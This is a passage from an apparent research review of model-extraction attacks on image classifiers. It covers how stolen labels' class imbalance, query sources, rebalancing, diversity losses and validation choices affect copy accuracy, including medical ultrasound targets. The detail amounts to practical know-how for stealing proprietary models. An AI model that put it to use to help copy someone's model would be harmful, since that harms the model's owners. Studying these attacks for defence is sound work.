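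The 3 million random-pixel images from 2021 left some classes without examples. They also failed more generally, and Correia-Silva and colleagues concluded that copying with them does not work. More such images would probably not help. A class that receives one answer in a million has only a 5% chance of never appearing in 3 million, so a missing class probably receives an even smaller share.

Random pixels can be enough for an easy task, though. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, sent 2 million images of random noise to a classifier of house-number digits. The target was 96.2% accurate and the copy reached 80.8%. When they sent 20 million noise images to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy reached only 32.8%. Their targets returned a probability for every class, while those in the 2021 Copycat study returned hard labels. A copy can learn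 something about a class from its probabilities even if that class is never the top prediction, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

More realistic pictures can also produce very uneven labels. *From Head to Tail* (2025), a paper on model inversion (reconstructing a model's training data from its outputs), found that a target assigned most of 20,000 generated pictures to a few classes. Doubling the sample barely changed the pattern, as one would expect, since it roughly doubles every class's count. Training the picture generator on a more varied set of faces made the distribution flatter, though still very uneven. A more powerful generator trained on the original faces made little difference.

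### Whether scarce classes come out worse

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) scored a target and its copy class by class. The target classified CIFAR-10 pictures, and the copy learned from the target's answers to 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Class | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 96% | 79% | 17 |
| Deer | 95% | 84% | 11 |
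| Airplane | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| Frog | 97% | 90% | 7 |
| Bird | 92% | 87% | 5 |
| Dog | 88% | 84% | 4 |
| Ship | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| Truck | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| Cat | 89% | 86% | 3 |
| Automobile | 97% | 95% | 2 |

The target labelled few of the photographs "horse" or "deer", and these two classes account for 28 of the 64 points lost in the last column. Even if eliminating this scarcity had reduced their losses to 4.5 points each, the average for the other eight classes, the copy's overall accuracy would have been only about two points higher, although the copy would have recognised many more horses.

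Scarcity may not be the whole cause, because the few examples the copy gets of a class may also be poor. If ImageNet has few photographs that resemble horses, the target will rarely answer "horse", and the photographs that do get that label may look little like real horses. Atli and colleagues suggested adding pictures for the scarce classes or removing low-confidence pictures, but they tested neither.

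Labels can be uneven even if the target and the query set are both balanced. *Respecting Transfer Gap in Knowledge Distillation* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added up the probabilities that teacher networks gave to the pictures in their own training sets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper treated both sets as balanced, yet some classes received more total probability than others. The pattern depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how widely each picture's probability is spread over the classes. A teacher might label a fluffy dog 80% "dog" and 20% "wolf", and a class that resembles many others can collect a lot of these fractions. This skew is in the soft labels, and the same teachers' hard labels could still be almost perfectly balanced.

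Niu and colleagues then ranked the classes of CIFAR-100 by how much probability each received and compared students trained with and without a teacher. On average across four pairs of networks, distillation raised accuracy by 5.1 points in the 25 classes with the most probability, 4.4 in the next 25, 2.8 in the third group and 0.9 in the last.

The scarce classes gained less, but the uneven soft labels were still better for them than the original labels alone. The gains could have shrunk down the ranking even if the skew did no harm. A class that resembles few others picks up little stray probability, and it may already be easy for the student to recognise, which leaves less room for improvement.

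### Discarding and repeating pictures

The simplest way to change the frequencies is to throw pictures away. If class *j* has a share *q*_j of the stolen labels and the copier wants it to have a share *t*_j, the largest fraction of the pictures that the copier can keep is

min_j (*q*_j / *t*_j).

For the 700 dogs, 250 cats and 50 rabbits, equal classes mean keeping 50 pictures of each animal and discarding 85% of the total. If the copier wants 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% rabbits, the number of cats limits how many pictures the copier can keep. The copier can keep all 250 cats with 125 dogs and 42 rabbits, and has to discard the other 58% of the pictures.

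The discarded pictures may include useful ones. The copy learns the boundary between dogs and rabbits from pictures on both sides of it, and a picture that the target only just labels as a dog is as informative as one it only just labels as a rabbit. Discarding dog pictures at random can therefore make the copy worse at recognising rabbits.

Repeating the scarce pictures avoids this loss. To make the classes equal without shrinking the set, the copier would discard about half of the dogs and repeat pictures until each class had about 333, with each rabbit picture appearing six or seven times. Repetition adds no information about rabbits, because the copier still knows the target's answer for only 50 of them. Any copy that fitted all the labels before still fits them afterwards, even if it puts the boundary in the wrong place between those 50 pictures.

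Repeating a picture gives it more weight in training, because a picture that appears seven times counts seven times in the loss. This can help if the copy is too small to fit everything, or if training is short. The Copycat copies trained for at most five passes through the data, so a picture that appeared once had at most five chances to influence them. But the copy may also memorise the details of a few pictures. If Correia-Silva and colleagues had kept the "contempt" class and made all eight classes equal, each "contempt" picture would have appeared more than 7,000 times.

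A copier can also crop or rotate pictures from rare classes and send the altered versions to the target. Unlike repeating the same pictures, this produces new answers, which give new information about the class's boundary. Reusing the original label for an altered picture saves a query, but that label is only a guess at what the target would have returned.

### The Copycat tests of balancing

In 2018, Correia-Silva and colleagues at first tried to give their copies' training data the same class frequencies as the targets' training sets. This meant discarding more than 40% of both the general and the in-domain pictures. They reported no benefit in preliminary results but gave no figures.

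For two of the tasks in this attempt, matching the target's training set was much the same as making the classes equal. The object target had learned from classes of equal size, and the researchers had used altered pictures to balance the facial expressions. The attempt is therefore weaker evidence about matching as a separate strategy than it seems.

Correia-Silva and colleagues suspected that the copies had too few pictures left to train on. Their later results make that unlikely for the general photographs. In most of the seven tasks in the 2021 study, accuracy levelled off at around 100,000 pictures, and a copier who discards 40% of 3.4 million still has about 2 million. The suspicion is more plausible for the in-domain sets, which were far smaller.

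Alternatively, the labels may not have been very uneven to begin with. If the researchers kept as many pictures as the formula allows and lost only slightly more than 40%, the scarcest class already had nearly 60% of its intended share, so balancing would have had little to correct.

The 2021 study made the classes equal in size by randomly repeating pictures in the scarce classes and discarding them from the common ones. Three of the copying experiments appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. The figures are the copy's macro-averaged accuracy as a percentage of the target's.

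| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, general photographs | 93.7% | 98.1% |
| Objects, general photographs | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Emotion API, general photographs | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Faces, in-domain pictures | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| Objects, in-domain pictures | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The copy of the face classifier improved by 4.4 points, while the copies of the object classifier and the Emotion API did slightly worse. The researchers also changed other settings in 2021. They removed duplicates from the general photographs, which left about 3.1 million, and stopped subtracting the "mean image" (the average of the target's training pictures) from each input, because a real copier wouldn't have that average.

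The second change, removing the mean image, probably doesn't explain the improvement for faces. The copies in the in-domain rows also did without the mean image, and their scores hardly moved. This evidence isn't decisive, because subtracting an average face may affect a photograph of a street differently from a photograph of a face.

Chance may have exaggerated the improvement. The three repeat face copies from 2021 averaged 96.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so 98.1% was high for the method, and the typical gain over the single 2018 copy is nearer 3 points. That is still more than two standard deviations, so something in the new procedure probably helped. Balancing is a reasonable candidate, but confirming it would require accuracies for the scarce expressions, which neither study reports.

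### Giving scarce classes more weight

Instead of changing the pictures, a copier can change how training counts them. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, used a method called logit adjustment for this when they copied medical classifiers. A logit is the raw score that a network gives a class before converting its scores to probabilities. In the usual form of the method, the loss on a picture with the stolen label *y* is

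−log [ exp(*z*_y + log *π*_y) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j + log *π*_j) ],

where *z*_j is the copy's logit for class *j* and *π*_j is that class's share of the training labels. The copier adds the offsets log *π*_j only during training.

If 90% of the labels are A and the other 10% are B, the offsets are −0.11 for A and −2.30 for B. During training, the copy gives a picture equal probabilities of being A or B when B's logit is 2.2 higher than A's before the offsets are added. When the copier removes the offsets after training, the same picture gets a 90% probability of being B. The copy therefore answers "B" whenever an ordinary copy would have given B a probability above 10%, instead of the usual 50%.

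This makes sense for original labels, where an ordinary model labels ambiguous pictures A just because A is more common, and the offsets remove that advantage. Stolen hard labels don't have this ambiguity, so the copy is uncertain about a picture only because it has too few nearby answers, too little capacity, or too little training.

Logit adjustment shifts such uncertain predictions towards the scarce class, B. This helps if the copy's region for B is too small. Otherwise, the copy will mislabel some A's that it had labelled correctly. The offset is the same for every picture, so it can move the boundary outwards but can't show where it should bend. Pictures on which the copy is nearly certain keep the same answer.

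Inverse-probability weighting, a statistical method for correcting samples that over-represent some groups, divides each item's loss by the item's chance of being in the sample. If that chance depends only on class, the weights in the two-class example are 1.1 for A and 10 for B, so each B counts nine times as much as each A. On average, this has the same effect as repeating every B nine times, and it likewise adds no new answers.

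Niu and colleagues developed a version that gives each picture its own weight. Their student has two output layers. One learns from the teacher, and the other learns only from the original labels. The weight on the teacher's answer is

*w* = 1 + *H*_distilled / *H*_original,

where each *H* is the cross-entropy between that layer's output and the original label. If the distilled layer has a loss of 1.2 on a picture and the other layer has 0.4, the weight is 4. If the losses are the other way round, it is 1.33. Pictures on which distillation is lagging behind therefore get more weight.

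On CIFAR-100, this raised the student's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points over ordinary distillation in all eight pairings of networks. On ImageNet, the gains were 1.2 and 2.2 points. The method needs safeguards against extreme weights, because one badly misclassified picture can outweigh the rest. When the comparison came from the teacher instead of a separate output layer and the logits were not put on a common scale, training failed to converge in some pairings and reached only 53% to 58% accuracy in others.

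These gains don't show that uneven classes were the problem, since the method weights individual pictures, whatever their class. Niu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from teachers trained with label smoothing, which slightly lowers the probability of the correct class in the training labels and spreads the rest over the other classes. These teachers gave more balanced outputs, and the weights helped less, as one would expect if they were correcting an imbalance. Their benefit shrank from 1.1 to 0.6 points in one pairing and from 1.5 to 0.5 in another.

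The same experiment shows that balanced outputs don't guarantee a better student. With ordinary distillation, the students of the more balanced teachers scored 66.2% and 72.7%, compared with 68.6% and 74.3% for those of the less balanced teachers. Label smoothing probably removed useful detail from the teachers' answers as well as evening them out.

A copier who has only stolen labels can't use this method, because both losses in the formula depend on the original labels. Replacing those labels with the target's answers would give more weight to pictures where the copy disagrees with the target. That could be useful, but it would be a different method and would need its own test.

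### Generating queries for scarce classes

Data-free attacks can obtain new examples of a scarce class. They train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, alongside the copy, and the copier can reward it for producing the classes that are missing. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, did this with a class-diversity loss. Let *α*_j be the average probability that the copy gives to class *j* over a batch of generated pictures. The loss is

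Σ_j *α*_j · log *α*_j,

which is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. With three classes and natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the copy puts every picture in one class with certainty. It is −0.75 for averages of 70%, 25% and 5%, and reaches its minimum of −1.10 when the averages are equal. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the generator towards pictures that the copy spreads evenly over the classes.

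The loss uses the copy's predictions because the copier can't see inside the target to work out how changing a picture would affect its answer. The generator may therefore produce pictures that the copy classifies as rabbits but the target doesn't. Training the copy on the target's answers to these pictures reduces this problem. It is harder to deal with a class to which the copy gives almost no probability, because small changes to a picture then hardly affect the class's average, and the generator gets little guidance on how to produce that class.

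The loss also measures only the average. If the copy gives every picture a one-third probability of being a cat, a dog or a rabbit, the loss is at its minimum even though the batch contains no clear example of any class.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the diversity loss by training with and without it. Their target was a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned hard labels, and their generator started from pictures of random overlapping shapes. At first, the target assigned very few of the generator's pictures to classes 1, 4 and 6 (automobiles, deer and frogs in the dataset's usual numbering). The labels stayed uneven without the diversity loss, but adding it made them nearly uniform and raised the copy's accuracy by about 6%.

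This comparison is cleaner than the one between the two Copycat studies because the researchers changed only the loss. It still doesn't isolate the effect of class frequencies, since a generator that produces more deer also produces different pictures. The researchers showed how many pictures fell into each class but did not give the copy's accuracy for each class, though they concluded that accuracy had risen evenly across all of them. If scarcity had been causing the harm, accuracy should have risen most for automobiles, deer and frogs. If accuracy did rise evenly, that suggests more varied pictures helped with every class.

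Sanyal and colleagues also used a discriminator, a second network that keeps the generated pictures similar to the starting ones. When they stopped updating it, the pictures degenerated and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.1%, a larger drop than the 6% from removing the diversity loss. They also found that an uneven start did little lasting harm once the generator could adapt. Grey starting shapes produced more even labels than coloured ones, and copies trained on the starting pictures scored 44.6% with grey shapes and 37.3% with coloured ones. By the end of the full attack, the scores were 67.0% and 65.8%.

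### Label entropy and the copy's accuracy

Liu and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the diversity of the target's answers is the key to a successful copy. They measured diversity as the entropy of the target's predicted probabilities. They used six kinds of picture to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.0% accuracy. The table gives the entropy in nats (units based on natural logarithms) and, in the next column, the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

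| Query pictures | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrities' faces) | 1.05 | 2.9 | 18.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.10 | 3.0 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 3.3 | 32.8% |
| Generated with a diversity loss | 1.95 | 7.0 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 8.7 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 92.5% |

Accuracy generally rises with entropy, but SVHN produced a better copy than random noise even though its labels were less even. Among the three sets with low entropy, accuracy rises from 18% to 37% while entropy hardly changes, so something else must account for the difference. Among the sets with high entropy, CIFAR-100 had more even labels than the generated pictures but gave almost the same accuracy.

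A bigger difficulty is that similarity to the target's training data could cause both the even labels and the copy's high accuracy. Most of the sets with even labels resemble that data. CIFAR-10 is the training data itself, and CIFAR-100 consists of similar small photographs. Faces and house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so the target puts most of them into a few classes, and the copy learns little about animals and vehicles from them.

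Liu and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their generated pictures don't look like CIFAR-10 photographs but worked about as well as CIFAR-100, so visual similarity can't be the whole explanation. But the copy's quality depends on how similar the pictures are in the target's internal representations, which a person can't judge by eye, and the researchers found evidence of this kind of similarity. When they plotted those representations, the generated pictures lay closer to the training pictures than random noise did, and copies generally improved as the two distributions came closer together.

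Liu and colleagues acknowledged that high entropy isn't necessary either. An earlier attack, DFME, trains its generator to find pictures on which the copy and the target disagree. Its labels were comparatively uneven, but its copy of the same target scored 86.9%, less than two points below theirs. Difficult pictures can apparently make up for much of the imbalance.

Liu and colleagues also compared three versions of the diversity loss. The first, which Sanyal and colleagues had used, was based on the batch's average probabilities. The second rewarded uncertainty about each picture separately, and the third counted how often each class was the copy's top answer. All three produced good copies, and the first did best on all three datasets. If even classes were all that mattered, counting top answers should have done at least as well, because it measures evenness most directly. It may have done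 worse because the count stays the same when a picture changes slightly, so it gives the generator little or no direction.

One of their experiments bears on whether to match the class frequencies in the target's training data. They trained a target on a version of CIFAR-10 with class sizes ranging from 3,200 to 5,000 pictures, then copied it with three attacks. Two of these aim for equal classes: their own, which scored 78.3%, and the soft-label version of the attack by Sanyal and colleagues, which scored 76.6%. DFME, which doesn't aim for equal classes, scored 77.6%, so that aim made no consistent difference. However, the imbalance was mild, with the largest class only 1.6 times the size of the smallest, and none of the three attacks tried to match it.

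More recent attacks still use a diversity loss, but that doesn't show that the loss explains their results. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) compared its method with DisGUIDE, an earlier attack, and gave the diversity loss the same weight in both. The new method scored 85.2% on CIFAR-10 and 56.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.8% and 50.2% for DisGUIDE. The improvement must therefore have come from something else, and the paper attributes it to a new way of training the generator that keeps its pictures from changing too much between rounds. The experiments on the method's components varied the learning rates and the number of training steps but always kept the diversity loss, so they don't measure its effect.

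## How the effects differ between image classification tasks

Results from different tasks are hard to compare because the experiments usually also differ in their networks, query sets and kinds of output. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of earlier attacks on image classifiers could be compared.

The 2021 study by Correia-Silva and colleagues avoids much of this problem because it applied one method to seven tasks. The targets and copies were all VGG-16 networks, and the targets returned hard labels. The researchers balanced the stolen labels the same way each time and sent every target the same 3,088,392 out-of-domain photographs. The last two columns give the copy's macro-averaged accuracy as a percentage of the target's.

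| Task | Classes | Target's accuracy | In-domain queries | Copy, in-domain | Copy, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 101 | 69.2% | 101,104 | 58.3% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.6% | 55,000 | 94.5% | 99.6% |
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 65,660 | 93.8% | 98.1% |
| Objects | 9 | 95.2% | 269,100 | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 99.9% | 19,600 | 98.6% | 99.7% |
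| House numbers | 10 | 92.4% | 26,032 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Traffic signs | 30 | 97.9% | 30,000 | 84.2% | 100.0% |

The out-of-domain copies did better in all seven tasks, but they were trained on 11 to 158 times as many pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues raised this objection to the 2018 experiments too. With equal numbers of pictures, in-domain queries may well be better. In the pedestrian task, a copy trained on 19,600 in-domain pictures came within about a point of one trained on 3.1 million unrelated photographs.

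The in-domain scores vary much more, and the variety of the pictures seems to matter more than their number. The copies reached almost 99% for pedestrians and house numbers, where the query pictures came from the same dataset as the target's training pictures, and about 94% for digits, expressions and objects, where they came from a different dataset. The 30,000 traffic-sign pictures also came from a different dataset, and many were altered versions of only 2,074 originals. The action pictures came from the target's dataset, but they were frames from just two videos of each action, so most were nearly identical to others in the set.

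Overlap between the photographs and the task doesn't explain which out-of-domain copies did best. Many of the photographs came from ImageNet, which has plenty of dogs, ships and trucks, so they had some overlap with the object classifier's task. They had much less in common with handwritten digits, yet the digit copy came closer to its target than the object copy did.

These scores are weak evidence of whether the copies learned their targets' mistakes. The digit target made very few mistakes for its copy to learn. The action target scored 69.2% and its copy 66.9%, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 36% to 98% of images (averaged over classes). Correia-Silva and colleagues did not report agreement, so it is unclear whether the copy learned the target's mistakes in the task with the most target mistakes.

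### Stolen and original labels on the same pictures

In five of the tasks, the researchers also trained a network on the in-domain pictures with their original labels. They had no original labels for the pedestrian and house-number queries. The accuracies below for stolen labels are calculated from the published ratios. The last column shows how much of the gap between the network trained on original labels and the target closed when stolen labels were used instead.

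| Task | Original labels | Stolen labels | Stolen ÷ original | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 29.7% | 40.3% | 135.9% | 27% |
| Handwritten digits | 93.6% | 94.1% | 100.5% | 9% |
| Facial expressions | 82.1% | 83.2% | 101.4% | 17% |
| Objects | 82.1% | 89.9% | 110.6% | 59% |
| Traffic signs | 82.9% | 82.4% | 99.5% | −3% |

Only actions and objects show a clear benefit from stolen labels. The differences for digits, expressions and traffic signs are about one percentage point or less and come from single runs, so they could be due to chance. The published ratio for objects differs slightly from the 109.5% calculated from the published accuracies.

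The ratio makes the benefit for actions look larger than it was. Stolen labels added 10.6 points for actions and 7.8 for objects, but the action network started from only 29.7%. A network that already scores 82% can't improve by 35.9%, because its score would exceed 100%. The benefit was about twice as large for objects when measured by the gap closed.

Even so, 10.6 points is a substantial gain from a target that was wrong on almost a third of the test set. A difference in labelling conventions, the most plausible explanation for the 2018 result on objects, doesn't explain this gain, because all the action pictures came from one dataset.

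The repetitive pictures are a better explanation. With original labels, every frame of a diving video is labelled "diving". A network can fit those labels by learning to recognise that particular pool, which won't help it with a different one. The target, which had been trained on about 1.8 million frames from other videos, labelled each frame separately. If it labelled some of the diving frames as another action, the copy could no longer fit the labels by recognising the pool alone, so some of the target's wrong answers might have helped the copy. Testing this would require knowing which labels the target changed, which the study doesn't report.

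Stolen labels brought no benefit for the traffic-sign classifier, even though its query pictures also came from a different dataset. This fits the idea that conventions matter for objects, because the same sign is unlikely to be labelled differently in two datasets.

The comparison cannot separate several other possible causes. The action task had the most classes, the least accurate target and the most repetitive query pictures. The number of classes alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the traffic sign task had the second most classes and showed no gain. The size of the query set is harder to rule out, because the two tasks with clear gains also had the two largest in-domain sets. With only five tasks, which differ in many ways, almost any of these factors could appear to explain the pattern.

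### Class frequencies and the number of queries

Each of the seven target models sorted the same photographs into its own set of classes. The action classifier might label a picture of a beach "surfing" and the pedestrian classifier might label it "no pedestrian", while the digit classifier has to label it as one of ten digits. Charts in the Correia-Silva study show that the photographs were spread unevenly across the classes and that the spread changed from task to task.

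The number of classes also limits how many examples each can have. If the 3.1 million photographs were divided evenly, each class would have about 1.5 million for the pedestrian classifier and about 30,600 for the action classifier.

To see how many queries each task needed, the researchers trained copies on 100,000, 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 3 million photographs. Accuracy levelled off at about 100,000 photographs for most tasks, but only after 1 million for actions. If the photographs were split evenly among the classes, 100,000 would give about 10,000 per class for digits, and 1 million would give about 9,900 per class for actions. This suggests that a copier needs roughly 10,000 photographs per class.

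The other tasks don't follow that rule. When the researchers estimated what an attack would cost, they counted a copy as successful if its accuracy passed 90% of the target's. They used 100,000 photographs for digits, objects and traffic signs, and 500,000 for the other four tasks. The sign classifier therefore needed at most about 3,300 photographs per class, while the pedestrian classifier, with only two classes, apparently needed more than 50,000 per class. One possible reason is that the target labelled few photographs "pedestrian", or that those it did looked little like real pedestrians.

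The number of queries needed also depends on the target, even for the same task. The researchers used 500,000 photographs to copy their own expression classifier, but needed 1 million to pass 90% when copying Microsoft's Emotion API. With 1.5 million, the API copy reached 96.2%, and doubling that to 3 million added only 0.2 points.

The amount of money that stolen labels could save also varies between tasks. Correia-Silva and colleagues estimated that human labels for the target's training set would cost $840 for pedestrians and $45,075 for actions. Copying would cost as much as those labels if a service charged $1.68 per 1,000 answers for pedestrians and $90.15 for actions. The Emotion API charged $1 per 1,000 answers at the time. The estimate for actions is probably too high, because it includes a separate charge for every frame, whereas a person could label a whole video at once.

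### Real and synthetic query pictures

The seven-task study compared in-domain and out-of-domain sets of very different sizes. Oliynyk and colleagues used equal numbers of queries to compare CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and images they generated with Stable Diffusion.

The synthetic images came from text prompts written for each class, such as "plane photo" or "brown frog photo". The bird prompts named about 30 kinds, because "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour. The generator also received a list of things to avoid, including blurry backgrounds, cropped images and partial views. Real photographs often have these features, so the list may have made the synthetic images tidier than those in the test set.

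If the prompt counts as the original label, the three targets were right on 88.5%, 91.4% and 96.8% of the held-out synthetic pictures. Their ResNet-18 copies, trained on 45,000 synthetic pictures, scored 78.9%, 77.1% and 73.8% respectively on the CIFAR-10 test set, so the more accurate targets produced worse copies. Wrong labels therefore can't be the main reason that synthetic pictures produced worse copies than real ones.

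The source of the query images mattered more when the copy was not pre-trained. Switching from CIFAR-10 to synthetic queries lowered the score of a pre-trained ResNet-18 copy of the SimpleNet target by 16 points, and that of a SimpleNet copy trained from scratch by 23 points.

Oliynyk and colleagues partly made up for the weakness of the synthetic pictures by choosing them with active learning. The copier trains a first version of the copy, then uses it to pick the most informative pictures to send next. Copies trained on 10,000 pictures chosen this way scored between 75% and 79%, about as well as those trained on 45,000 random ones.

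Synthetic pictures can also give stronger results. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a copy with 88.8% accuracy from a CIFAR-10 target with 93.9%, using soft labels and 5,000 queries. On four small subsets of ImageNet, its copies reached about 91% of the accuracy of their targets, which ranged from 78.2% to 92.4%. The query budgets for these subsets ranged from 30 to 1,000. A network can't learn much about birds or fruit from so few answers, so most of what these copies learned probably came from the image generator.

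### When validation scores mislead

The obvious way to judge a copy before using it is to hold back some of the labelled queries and check how often the copy gives the target's answer on them. Oliynyk and colleagues compared copies' scores on 5,000 held-back pictures with their scores on the CIFAR-10 test set. The results below are for ResNet-18 copies trained on 45,000 queries.

| Queries and target | Accuracy, held-out queries | Accuracy, real test | Fidelity, held-out queries | Fidelity, real test |
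|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, SimpleNet | 67.2% | 87.6% | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| CINIC-10, ResNet-34 from scratch | 71.0% | 89.4% | 77.9% | 89.6% |
| CINIC-10, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 77.5% | 91.4% | 83.5% | 91.8% |
| Synthetic, SimpleNet | 93.3% | 78.9% | 90.8% | 78.8% |
| Synthetic, ResNet-34 from scratch | 95.1% | 77.1% | 92.9% | 77.3% |
| Synthetic, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 97.7% | 73.8% | 97.5% | 74.0% |

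A copier using synthetic pictures would think the last copy was nearly perfect, though it disagreed with the target on about a quarter of real pictures. A copier using CINIC-10 would underestimate every copy. With CIFAR-10 queries, the copier's estimates would be very close to the copies' actual scores.

The held-out synthetic pictures came from the same generator and prompts as the training pictures. A high score on them shows that the copy has learned the target's answers for that kind of picture, but real photographs may differ from anything the generator produced.

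The synthetic scores also rank the copies in the wrong order. The copy of the pre-trained target is over 4 points more accurate than the copy of the SimpleNet target on held-out synthetic pictures, but 5 points less accurate on real ones. The scores can also mislead a copier about whether more queries help. Increasing the synthetic queries for the pre-trained target from 5,000 to 20,000 raised held-out accuracy from 96.9% to 97.6% but lowered accuracy on real pictures from 72.0% to 69.0%. Oliynyk and colleagues chose their training settings by validation scores, as a real copier would have to, so some of the synthetic copies may have been worse than they needed to be.

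On the held-out synthetic pictures, the SimpleNet target matched the prompt 88.5% of the time and its copy 93.3%, so the copy must have corrected at least two-fifths of the target's mistakes. The other two copies also beat their targets. The copies' pre-training on ImageNet may have helped, but the improvement could also come from a copy averaging out its target's scattered errors.

Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the different scores to dataset complexity. They describe CINIC-10 as more complex than CIFAR-10 and the synthetic pictures as simpler, and recommend query data at least as complex as the target's own data. But they infer complexity from the same gap between validation and test scores that it is supposed to explain. Synthetic pictures also differ from photographs in other ways, and two alternative datasets are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers say their conclusion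 needs further study for out-of-domain queries.

A copier can check whether a validation score is misleading by comparing the copy's answers with the target's on a small sample of real in-domain photographs, which need no human labels. If the two agree on 74% of 400 photographs, the margin of error is about 4 points, far too small to explain the gap between 74% and a validation score of 97.5%.

### Which features of a task matter

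Stolen labels help most when the target is much more accurate than any network the copier could train on the original labels. The action target scored 39.5 points higher than the network trained on original labels, and the copy gained 10.6. The Emotion API scored 47 points lower than such a network, and using its labels lowered the copy's score by 47 points. A target with low accuracy can therefore come with either a large gain or a large loss. Traffic signs are the exception, because the target scored 15 points higher but its labels didn't help. The limited variety of the pictures was probably a bigger obstacle there than the labels.

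Task difficulty is a better guide than the number of classes to how closely an out-of-domain copy matches its target. In the seven-task study, the copies' relative scores fall in nearly the same order as the targets' accuracies. The rank correlation between the two is 0.86 (identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give values close to 0), or 0.77 without the action task. The rank correlation between relative score and number of classes is about −0.1. However, the relative scores span only 3.3 points, so chance may account for part of the order.

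A task's difficulty matters more when the copy is a smaller network. Correia-Silva and colleagues copied the other targets into AlexNet, as they had the action classifier. The digit copy reached 99.2% of its target's accuracy, but the expression copy reached only 83.7%. AlexNet was also well behind VGG-16 on expressions, as it was on actions, when the researchers trained it on the target's own data. A copier with a small network can therefore expect the largest losses on tasks that are already hard for that network.

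On the pedestrian task, the AlexNet copy scored 97.7%, while an AlexNet trained on the target's own pictures and original labels scored 90.8%. The target's training set had 23,520 pictures, the fewest of the seven tasks, and the copy's had 3.1 million. When original data is that scarce, a small network can learn more from many stolen labels than from the few correct ones, even if the pictures with stolen labels have little to do with the task.

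## Medical images, text classifiers and language models

Accuracy and fidelity count every error equally, but in medicine one kind of error can do far more harm than another. Missing a cancer is usually worse than sending a healthy patient for a second scan. Medical papers therefore report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases a model detects, and specificity, the share of other cases it correctly clears.

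### Missed cancers and false alarms

Raj and colleagues copied a classifier that sorts ultrasound images of the gallbladder into normal, benign and malignant. The target was trained on 1,255 images, 265 of them malignant. They trained the copies on the target's hard labels for 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos. The published percentages fit a test set of 42 malignant images and 80 others, so they can be converted to counts.

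| | Sensitivity | Cancers missed | Specificity | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 92.9% | 3 | 90.0% | 8 | 90.2% |
| Plain ResNet-50 copy | 61.9% | 16 | 85.0% | 12 | 66.4% |
| ResNet-50 copy, fuller method | 81.0% | 8 | 80.0% | 16 | 71.3% |

The plain copy missed 16 cancers and the target missed 3, so at least 13 of the copy's misses were not inherited from the target. Overall, the copy got 41 of the 122 images wrong and the target got 12 wrong, so the copy could have inherited less than a third of its errors from the target.

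The fuller method raised accuracy by only five points, but it halved the number of missed cancers while producing four more false alarms. If a clinic counted one missed cancer as ten false alarms, the plain copy's errors would equal 172 false alarms, the improved copy's 96, and the target's 38.

Raj and colleagues observed that the stolen labels were often unevenly spread over the classes, and they included logit adjustment in the fuller method to help the scarce classes. The gain can't be credited to that step, because the method also trained the copy on thousands of unlabelled frames, with guidance from the plain copy and from a running average of the new one. When a peer reviewer asked for tests of each part, they replied that in experiments on CIFAR-10 the guidance from the plain copy mattered most and that logit adjustment "yielded mixed results".

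The results also varied with the copy's design. The fuller method raised sensitivity in two of the three other networks, from 66.7% to 69% and from 78.6% to 90%. In the third, sensitivity fell from 83.3% to 74%, so that copy missed about four more cancers.

"Malignant" may not have been a scarce label. The class counts don't appear in the paper, its supplement or the description that Raj and colleagues published with their code. About 78% of the frames in the video collection came from patients with malignant disease. If the target's labels matched the patients' diagnoses, "malignant" was the most common stolen label, and logit adjustment would have made the copy less likely to predict it. But a frame from a cancer patient's video need not show the tumour, so the labels may have been distributed quite differently.

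The second target classified lung ultrasound images as COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or healthy. The table gives the share of each class that the models classified correctly. One copy was trained on queries chosen to differ from one another.

| | COVID-19 | Pneumonia | Healthy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 83.4% | 95.4% | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| Plain copy, random queries | 40.1% | 74.7% | 80.2% | 66.0% |
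| Plain copy, varied queries | 57.3% | 69.0% | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Fuller method, random queries | 33.1% | 72.4% | 81.5% | 63.9% |

Here the method with logit adjustment further worsened performance on the weakest class. The two plain copies have almost the same overall accuracy, but one recognises 17 percentage points more of the COVID-19 cases. The target's training set contained 655 images of COVID-19 and only 349 of pneumonia, yet the copies did better on pneumonia, so the class sizes would not have predicted which disease the copies would miss.

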